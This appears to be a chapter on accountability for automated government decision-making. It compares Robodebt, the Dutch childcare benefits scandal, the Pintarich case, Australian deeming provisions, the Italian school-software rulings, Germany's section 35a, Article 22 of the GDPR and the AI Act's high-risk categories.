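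Before Robodebt, compliance officers used averaging as a last resort when they could not get enough information from employers and other sources, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Robodebt skipped the search for that information. Officials expected it to carry out 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion, which the old manual method could not have done. The calculation was simple enough for a spreadsheet, and officials had chosen it. The software sped up the process and removed the compliance officer who might have phoned an employer and found that the person had lost their job.

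Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Some lost much more. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave and had already agreed to a payment plan. She told the news agency AAP that afterwards she could not afford medical care for her sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

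### The warnings before the Amato case

The government had reasons to doubt Robodebt from the start. Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and legislation. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, because the law required officials to look at what a person earned in each fortnight.

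Some people successfully challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed officials' decisions. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government neither stopped the scheme nor appealed, so no court had to decide whether the method was lawful. Murphy criticised this because an appeal would have settled the question and could have spared many people.

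The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also looked into Robodebt in 2017. Social Services gave him misleading information about its legal advice. In April he concluded that the system was operating consistently with the legislation, a finding the government could quote against its critics. Human Services, which had paused averaging in January, resumed it in August.

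In the test case *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the government agreed on 27 November 2019 to a Federal Court order declaring one averaged debt invalid. Two months earlier the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Australian legislation can treat a computer's output as an official's decision, but that could not make the debt valid, because no official had the power to raise it. Because the government conceded the case, there was no trial at which ministers or officials had to explain what they had known.

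### What the government paid

Gordon Legal, a Melbourne law firm, had started a class action eight days before the *Amato* order. The government withdrew the A$1.763 billion in averaged debts and promised to refund the A$751 million it had recovered. It had already repaid A$707.9 million when it settled the class action for a further A$112 million, including legal costs. By then, the dispute was mostly about interest on money the government had held unlawfully.

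Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission, released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two people covered by the first settlement, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against it. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official acted unlawfully, knew or did not care that the act was unlawful, and knew it was likely to cause harm or ignored that risk. The government agreed to a new settlement a year later. Attorney-General Rowland said in the announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, that it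 would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of the earlier A$112 million:

- up to A$475 million in compensation, from which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case
- up to A$60 million to administer the payments
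- up to A$13.5 million for the claimants' legal costs.

People who repaid more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than their correct debt, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Beach also allowed claims by people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death.

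People who answered the first letter with payslips and then received a debt based on those payslips get nothing. They went through much of the same distress, but their debts were not calculated by averaging.

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says that Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028. On that schedule, some people will have waited 13 years from the start of the scheme.

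The new claim accused five senior officials of misfeasance, but the government would have been liable for them as their employer. Beach thought that part of the case would have been "smooth sailing". The settlement requires no payment from the officials. The new documents about what individuals knew helped increase the amount the public is paying.

### The Royal Commission's findings on ministers

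Australia's new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. Such an inquiry can compel people to give evidence but cannot punish them for what it finds. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023. In *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek quote her conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

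Holmes criticised several ministers by name:

- **Scott Morrison** was minister for social services when cabinet approved the scheme in 2015. In February he signed a document that said averaging would need new legislation. A month later, the proposal he took to a cabinet committee said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Holmes found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask what had changed.
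- **Alan Tudge**, the human services minister from 2016, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Holmes called this an abuse of his power.
- **Christian Porter**, a later social services minister, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had on the scheme.
- **Stuart Robert** defended the accuracy of the debts in 2019 with figures that he knew could not be right.

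The findings on Porter and Robert appear in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Robert had argued that he owed the cabinet his public support, but Holmes replied that nothing compels a minister to knowingly make a false statement. Collective responsibility required Robert to defend the policy or resign, but it did not require him to vouch for incorrect figures.

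None of the four was still a minister when Holmes reported, eight years after the scheme began, so Parliament could no longer remove any of them from a ministry. Morrison had become prime minister in 2018, while Robodebt was running, and lost the 2022 election. Voters may have punished his government partly for Robodebt, but they had many other reasons for their votes.

### The disciplinary cases against officials

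Holmes put her recommendations for further action against individuals in a sealed chapter, to avoid prejudicing any later trial. Some went to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials. The commission had 16 cases, including later referrals from agency heads and a minister.

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each run the Department of Human Services. Campbell's 12 breaches included failing to ensure that her department sought legal advice in 2017, and restarting averaging that August when she knew or should have known that the debts could be wrong. The reviewers did not uphold an allegation that she had misled cabinet.

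Leon had 13 breaches, some for telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the legal position was "not uncertain". She had also been slow to pass on the Solicitor-General's advice and to stop averaging. She had one more breach than Campbell, but this does not make her more responsible, since one act can break several parts of the code. Leon had raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with her chief lawyer in 2018. That makes her statement to the Ombudsman harder to excuse, but it also sets her apart from officials who never asked whether the scheme was lawful.

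Neither woman could receive a penalty, because both had left the public service. If they apply for public service work within five years, they must disclose the findings when asked. Several others had also resigned or retired. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports sanctions against four serving employees, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. According to the commission's statement, one of the four retired before the penalty could take effect.

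Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could investigate former agency heads. The amendment allowed the commission to finish the cases against Campbell and Leon, but gave it no power to fine or demote people who no longer worked for the government.

### The anti-corruption investigation

Holmes also referred Morrison and five officials, including Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In April 2024 the commission decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation, which began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour. *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), the commission's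 statement of 11 March, confirms that Brereton took no part in the investigation.

Kilgour's team questioned the six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings over 35 days. It cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials of corruption, and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, told colleagues at Social Services in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, and removed the word from the draft proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving out the 2014 legal advice.

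Withnell's deception only partly explains why the cabinet committee approved the scheme. By then, the two colleagues he had misled knew that it involved averaging and had come to accept Human Services' view that this was no different in principle from the earlier practice of averaging as a last resort.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, and its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains why. Witnesses must answer the commission's questions, but the law stops prosecutors from using those answers against them in a criminal trial. Withnell admitted to the commission that he had always known the scheme involved averaging, and Wilson admitted that she had probably left out the legal advice. Kilgour thought that without these admissions a jury would have reasonable doubt.

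#### Why the commission cleared Morrison

Kilgour treated corruption as separate from a minister's responsibility for a department's failures. Corruption would require Morrison himself to have breached his duty to act honestly and in good faith. She accepted his evidence that he had not seen a conflict between the February document and the March proposal. Departments often settled their differences while a proposal was being developed, and their most senior officials signed off the final version.

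The workload supported his account. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. The committee met for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget, and its members relied mainly on Department of Finance summaries. Kilgour believed that if Morrison had asked why legislation was no longer needed, officials would probably have said that they now understood the scheme better. Holmes had thought Morrison would have learned that Human Services had supposedly dropped averaging.

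In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result as a rejection of Holmes's key findings. That is fair as to his honesty, but Kilgour's finding that Morrison was not corrupt does not show that he did his job well. It is also compatible with Holmes's criticism that he failed to ask an obvious question. Morrison had read a warning about the law five weeks before the committee approved a scheme that took no account of it.

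Kilgour's explanation is also a worrying description of cabinet government. Ministers trusted summaries that depended on the departments, and one department had misled the other. She concluded that an independent lawyer's written opinion would very likely have stopped the scheme or forced the government to change the law first.

The Australian Federal Police separately investigated whether a witness had lied to the Royal Commission. The AFP's *Update on Robodebt allegations* says they closed the case for lack of admissible evidence of intent. In March 2026 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, told parliament that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission were complete. By December nobody had faced a criminal charge over the scheme.

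### What went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work can get a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks later whether the amount was right. The parents pay the rest of the fee themselves and must be able to prove that they did.

The harm came from a risk-scoring model, officials who hunted for fraud, and a law that officials and judges applied harshly, though news stories often blame the algorithm alone.

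#### The risk-scoring model

From 2013, the tax authority used software to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The software learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the software had picked them.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, found the use of this indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A parent without Dutch nationality could face a closer check than a neighbour with the same income and childminder. The software influenced who came under suspicion, but it did not calculate the debts or decide that a parent had to repay everything.

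#### The fraud teams

Officials also selected families without the model. In 2014 a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of parents who used it before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and recommended in 2017 that the authority compensate them.

That March, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had reached much the same conclusion in an internal memo. Her superiors did not act on it. In December 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

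The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on weak grounds. That label barred them from an affordable payment plan, so a family that owed tens of thousands of euros could lose its wages or its car.

#### The all-or-nothing rule

The debts were so large mainly because of how the tax authority read the legislation. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 in a year. The benefit covers 90 per cent, or €10,800, and she must pay the other €1,200, but she can prove that she paid only €1,000. A proportionate rule would give her 90 per cent of the €11,800 she can show was paid, and she would owe €180. Under the tax authority's reading, she would have no right to any benefit and would have to repay the full €10,800.

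The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this approach for years, until it ruled on 23 October 2019 that the authority could take proportionality into account.

Any check that found the missing €200 would have ruined this parent, even if the model had been perfectly unbiased. The model's bias would also have done less damage if a small gap in her paperwork had cost her €180. In Robodebt, by contrast, the software itself produced a false figure, and often no official looked at it before a demand went out.

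### The Dutch inquiries and the privacy fines

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam, a Christian Democrat, published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the harsh legislation, and the courts, which had upheld it. It found that ministers had often given parliament late or incomplete information. As a result parliament, the main political forum, had struggled to see the problem, as had the Australian Ombudsman.

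A second, broader inquiry, led by the Socialist Michiel van Nispen, reported in February 2024. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") traced the scandal to years of political pressure to fight fraud. It again found fault with all three branches of government and warned that similar harm could happen again.

These findings are fair, but they raise Bovens's problem of many hands. If ministers, officials, members of parliament and judges all failed, a forum still has to decide whom to sanction, and parliament, one such forum, was itself at fault.

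In December 2021 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data. In April 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of around 270,000 suspected fraudsters, some of whom had trouble getting a payment plan because of an unproven suspicion. The tax authority paid both fines from public funds, and the money went back to the state's treasury, so the fines were more an official condemnation than a financial loss to anyone.

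### The cabinet resigns and Rutte returns

Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019 after sustained criticism in parliament. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned over Van Dam's report on 15 January 2021. Under collective responsibility, ministers who had never dealt with childcare benefits gave up their posts too.

Most of the ministers kept working after the cabinet resigned, because by Dutch custom a cabinet that has resigned stays on as a caretaker until a new one is ready. An election was already due on 17 March. Only Eric Wiebes, who had previously been responsible for the tax authority, left immediately. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, had stepped down as leader of the opposition Labour Party the day before the cabinet resigned.

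Rutte's party again won the most seats. He remained prime minister during a record 299 days of negotiations, then formed a cabinet in January 2022 with the same four parties as before. Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister when the previous cabinet fell, became foreign minister.

The resignation mattered because it forced the government to admit a grave injustice and gave voters a chance to judge the government within two months. But they judged Prime Minister Rutte on his whole record, including the pandemic, and kept him in office, so the resignation had no lasting consequence for him.

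### Why Dutch prosecutors did not act

In May 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax authority to the public prosecutors for suspected discrimination and *knevelarij*, the crime of demanding money as an official while knowing it is not owed. On 7 January 2021, eight days before the cabinet resigned, the prosecutors announced that they would not open a criminal investigation.

One reason was that Dutch law gives the state, including the tax authority, immunity from prosecution. The prosecutors also saw no sign that individual officials had knowingly demanded money parents did not owe, or had set out to discriminate. They considered the failures a matter for political debate rather than the criminal courts.

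The prosecutors had a strong point about what the officials knew. Until October 2019, the Netherlands' highest administrative court kept ruling that the authority could demand everything back. Australian officials had no such excuse after 2017, when a series of tribunal decisions went against them. Dutch officials who had read Palmen's memo would find it harder to plead ignorance, but the memo described bad treatment of a group of parents and did not prove that a particular person had committed a crime.

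The immunity is harder to defend. It meant the organisation could be held to account only through politics, where the most severe consequence was a resignation two months before an election.

### Who answered, and how soon

The table counts calendar years from the start of Robodebt in 2015 and from the Eindhoven case in 2014, although some Dutch parents had suffered before then.

| Forum | Years | Against whom | Consequence |
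|---|---:|---|---|
| **Australia** | | | |
| Appeals tribunal | 2 | Human Services | Individual debts rejected, but the scheme continued |
| Federal Court, *Amato* | 4 | The government | One debt declared invalid |
| Federal Court, class action | 6 and 11 | The government | A$112 million, then up to A$548.5 million |
| Royal Commission | 8 | Ministers and officials | Public criticism and referrals |
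| Public Service Commission | 9 | 12 current and former officials | Penalties recommended for four |
| Anti-Corruption Commission | 11 | Morrison and five officials | Two findings of corruption, no prosecution |
| **Netherlands** | | | |
| National Ombudsman | 3 | Tax authority | Recommended compensation |
| Council of State | 5 | Tax authority | End of the all-or-nothing rule |
| Parliament | 5 and 7 | Snel, then the whole cabinet | Resignations |
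| Public prosecutors | 7 | Tax authority | No investigation |
| Data Protection Authority | 7 and 8 | Tax authority | Fines of €6.45 million |

The Australian government had refunded more than A$700 million over the Robodebt scheme before the first official faced a disciplinary penalty. No minister left office over the scheme while it was running.

Politicians faced consequences sooner in the Netherlands than in Australia. A junior minister and then the whole cabinet resigned before most parents had received anything, though these consequences were smaller than the word "resignation" suggests. The officials did not face a criminal court. In December 2020 the government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many of them waited years for an assessment of their remaining losses.

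Money is easier to obtain than punishment because a claimant only has to show that the state had no right to the money. To punish an official, a forum usually needs evidence of what that person knew, and in both countries the people who had the evidence were slow to share it. The forum also has to act before the official leaves the job. When Australia's disciplinary reviewers finished, eight of the 12 people who had broken the code of conduct no longer worked for the public service.

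## Can a computer take an official decision? What courts and statutes say

Investigators in the Australian and Dutch benefits cases had to find out what officials knew before anyone could punish them. A 2018 Australian tax case also depended on an official's state of mind. The court held that a letter his computer had produced was not a decision, because he had not made up his mind.

### The Pintarich case

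Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel the interest, and the request went to Mr Celantano, an official in Hobart. Celantano spoke to both men, and Pintarich asked him to put the outcome in writing so that he could borrow the money to pay.

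The tax office's letter of 8 December said the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It described this as a "payout figure" that included an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, which lent him what he needed, and he paid on the last day. The sum was about A$318,000 less than the November total.

Celantano had not meant to cancel any interest. He had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system had generated the letter and sent it from another office. He had not read it and could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. He also believed, wrongly, that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than A$75,000. In May 2016 the tax office cancelled only a very small part of the interest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that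 the tax office had no power to make this second decision because it had already decided the matter in December 2014.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. They accepted that this might seem unfair and thought it unlikely to happen often.

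Justice Kerr disagreed. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to decide in bulk. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared Celantano to someone who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. But he accepted that a person who received a tax demand from a dog catcher could safely ignore it, because it would not have even the appearance of legal effect.

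Kerr's approach is fairer to people who receive official letters. They can read the text but cannot know what the official was thinking, and the majority's test lets the agency use that official's evidence to avoid being bound by what it wrote. The majority's view has some merit, because the law allows the tax office to cancel interest only in certain circumstances and nobody had checked whether they applied. But that is a reason to correct a bad decision, not to hold that there was none. Kerr pointed out that the tax office could have argued that the mistake made the decision invalid, and had chosen not to.

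The High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). Its commentator thought the debate over what counts as a decision was no practical help in running a modern tax system. Pintarich's lawyers had also tried to add claims based on contract and estoppel, a rule that can hold someone to a statement that another person has relied on, but they raised these claims too late. A taxpayer in his position would now be wise to ask the official to confirm that the letter means what it appears to mean.

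The majority's test is even more awkward when no official is involved. If a program refuses a benefit on its own, nobody has reached a conclusion, so on a strict reading the applicant has no decision to appeal. The judges said their general test might not suit every issue, so a later court could avoid that result. Australia's parliament has usually avoided it by legislating.

### Australia's deeming provisions

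A deeming provision treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Australian social security law has contained one since 2001. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), from the Attorney-General's Department, had counted 46 instances of legislation authorising automated decisions by November 2024, in areas including migration, aged care and veterans' benefits. Most of the systems that make these decisions follow fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating a payment.

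The wording of Australia's *National Health Act 1953* is typical. When a computer program acts under an arrangement, the person responsible for that arrangement "is taken to have taken the administrative action". Because the law treats that person as the decision-maker, it no longer matters whether anyone went through a mental process.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments on drafting legislation, says that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision under an Act. The legislation must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible. This will usually be a minister, a department head or a chief executive. The guidance adds that the nominee can be an organisation with its own legal personality, which seems inconsistent with the requirement for a natural person.

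The result resembles the Carltona principle, under which an official's decision counts as the minister's. But the assistant secretary in Carltona had considered the factory and could explain why the ministry wanted it. Under a deeming provision, the named official may never have heard of the case, and perhaps no one else has either. The provision also gives the official no new power over the outcome, which is why it could not make the Robodebt debts lawful.

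#### Automating discretion in the disability scheme

Australia went further in August 2026, when the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) became law. The scheme funds support for disabled people and had 774,456 participants in March, according to the Parliamentary Library's digest of the bill (2026).

According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), published in July, the chief executive could arrange for a program to act in her place, and its actions would count as hers for all purposes. Those actions could include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement, or "a state of mind being formed". The taxpayer in Pintarich lost because a state of mind was missing, but this legislation would let a program's action count as forming one.

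Before a program can make a judgement of this kind, the chief executive must publish rules that link particular facts to a fixed outcome. A program might approve a claim for equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any claim that does not fit the rules goes to a human official. The chief executive therefore exercises the discretion once, when writing the rules, and the program applies them to each claim.

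That is a sensible way to approve cheap equipment, but it is harder to defend where a discretion exists so that someone can take account of unusual circumstances. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a University of Technology Sydney submission on the bill, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) say that, as far as they know, such explicit authority to automate discretion is unprecedented in Australian law. They cite the New South Wales Ombudsman's view that if officials stop exercising genuine discretion because of a machine, its outputs are unlawful under the statute that gave the officials that discretion. Parliament can answer that legal objection by changing the statute, but a standard rule still won't suit a person whose disability the drafters did not foresee.

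Brennan and colleagues also object that only the chief executive personally can replace a program's decision with a better one, and that she has no duty to consider every request. Staff who noticed a mistake could not correct it themselves under this power. The department replies that people keep their ordinary rights of review, including merits review, in which a tribunal can make the decision afresh. Notices must also disclose that a computer made the decision. These protections are useful, but people have to know about them and have the energy to use them, and one chief executive can't read many complaints.

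The power to replace decisions can also hurt the person it is meant to help. A deeming provision identifies who made a decision, but the decision can still be replaced, and the replacement can take effect from the day of the original. If a similar law had covered Pintarich's letter, the letter would have counted as a decision, but the tax office could have replaced it with a less generous one backdated to December 2014.

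#### Reform in 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, although the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that in July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing a framework. The information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

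Aged care shows why it matters that a human has the right to object. A tool that became mandatory in November 2025 classified older people for funding, and the human assessors who collected the information could not override it. By the time a Senate inquiry examined the system, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complains that the government's later fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, introduced on 7 September, would require human oversight and a power to override in high-risk cases across the whole government. Private members' bills like hers rarely pass without government support.

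The disability scheme must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, under an amendment described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A broader duty begins on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include details of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Disclosure will help people ask questions, but it does not give anyone the power to overrule a program's decision.

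### The Italian school software

Italian judges set conditions for automated decisions without waiting for a statute. The cases began with a 2015 school reform, after which the education ministry used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts around the country. Some teachers had to move to distant provinces while posts they had wanted went to lower-ranked colleagues, and nobody could explain why.

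The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in Consiglio di Stato, no. 2270 (2019). It welcomed software for large, standardised procedures but held that the usual principles of public administration still applied. *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019) explains that the court treated the algorithm as an administrative act in the form of software, so the rule it followed had to be knowable. The ministry had to be able to explain that rule in ordinary legal terms, including the data and priorities it used, and not just publish code that only a programmer could understand. A judge also had to be able to review the rule.

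In December the ministry lost another appeal, this time over teachers' transfers in Calabria. That ruling, Consiglio di Stato, no. 8472 (2019), set three conditions:

- **The rule must be knowable.** The people affected must be able to find out that the authority is using an automated process and understand how it works.
- **The algorithm must not be the only decider.** A human being must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it.
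- **The algorithm must not discriminate.** The authority must use suitable methods and correct inaccurate data that could lead to discrimination.

The court also required that the decision be attributable to the authority that holds the legal power, and that this authority itself be able to check the software's logic and results. This requirement goes further than an Australian deeming provision, which can name an official without ensuring that the official understands the program. In Loi and Spielkamp's hiring example, a public servant who cannot say why the software ranked one applicant above another would fail this test, even though her name is on the decision.

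Suppliers often object that their code is a trade secret. The Council of State was unsympathetic, because a company that supplies software for exercising public power accepts the need for openness. Rules on access differ between countries. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a comparative study, considers an applicant who asks to see the source code of an assignment algorithm. In Austria, an authority could refuse access to protect trade secrets even if the code was in the official file, while the chapter on China reports general support for this kind of transparency. For most applicants, a clear explanation would be more useful than the code.

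Article 30 of Italy's 2023 procurement code applies all three of these principles to public contracts. It gives companies a right to know about automated decisions that concern them and requires a human contribution capable of checking, validating or rejecting the result. In Italy, the heating company that Diella excluded in the invented tender could therefore demand to know how the software had counted its engineers.

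A 2025 law goes further and makes the human official the only person responsible for decisions in which the administration has used AI. That gives an affected person someone to question, but it could be hard on an official whose managers insist on a system they know is unreliable.

These protections can depend on which court hears the case. In 2023 an administrative court in Rome held that using software to assign substitute teachers was not a public decision, because the ministry was acting as an employer. Marongiu explains in *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* that the dispute therefore belonged in the ordinary courts. Teachers affected by fairly similar software could therefore have their cases heard in different courts.

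### Germany's rule against automated discretion

German law avoids much of this argument by restricting what a machine may decide. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority can issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement.

"Discretion" here means a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to ban a demonstration or impose conditions on it. "Judgement" means assessing something that the law leaves partly open, such as how well a student has answered an exam question. Calculating a fee from a published table requires neither. Section 35a does not cover a decision that an official makes after reading a computer's recommendation, because that decision is not fully automated.

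Under separate rules for tax, a German tax office can issue an assessment automatically, but a human official must look at the case if the taxpayer uses a free-text field on the return to explain why they think it is unusual. This simple safeguard would have helped many people in Robodebt, who knew they had not earned the same amount every fortnight.

Section 35a is more cautious than the Australian disability scheme. The Australian approach turns discretion into rules and then automates them, whereas the German provision does not let software make discretionary decisions at all. The Italian ruling of December 2019 is closer to the Australian approach, since the judges saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. The German rule is easier to apply, but a legislature can still allow software to make a decision by replacing a flexible test with a rigid one,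 and the citizen then loses the flexibility anyway.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

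An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having a person with no real influence approve whatever the software suggests. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic.

#### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

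The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule with *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could have been left without an explanation from either organisation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency denied having decided anything.

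The ruling matters for governments that describe their software as an assistant. If AKSHI scored individual applicants for a grant and a ministry almost always followed the scores, a court applying *SCHUFA* could treat AKSHI's score as the decision, whatever the software's official title. It is less certain how closely the ministry would have to follow the scores, because the Court of Justice did not set a percentage.

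In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. She wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her. The court held that people in her position must receive an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

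The agency relied on trade secrets to withhold information. The court ruled that the agency must give any information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which reviews what the customer cannot see and weighs the interests on both sides. A national law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

Neither ruling would help a company that lost a tender, because the GDPR protects natural persons. The invented hospital's software processed the names and certificates of Company A's engineers, who have rights over their own data. But the decision excluded their employer, and the engineers would struggle to show that it affected them significantly enough for Article 22. A self-employed engineer bidding alone would have a much better claim.

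### Is procurement high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the danger of trusting it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The members of the hospital's evaluation committee would not meet that requirement if nobody had trained them to question a score.

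These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain practices, however, have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 chatbot providers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

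Some press coverage of Diella assumed that the Act classified procurement as high-risk. It does not appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas.

| Use by a public authority | Listed in Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Ranking people who apply for a job | Yes, under employment |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential benefits | Yes, under essential services |
| Helping a judge research and interpret the law | Yes, under the administration of justice |
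| Scoring companies' bids for a public contract | No |

The hospital is buying a heating system, not hiring the engineers in Company A's bid, though one could argue that scoring them amounts to assessing job candidates. The European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list only within the eight existing areas, so including tenders in general would probably take an amendment by the EU's legislators. Although a biased tender system could waste large sums of public money, the list concentrates on dangers to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company that loses a contract already has the special remedies of procurement law.

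If the Act did cover Diella's work in tenders, an override button alone would not make the system safe. Finding out whether people notice a machine's mistakes requires separate evidence about how they work.

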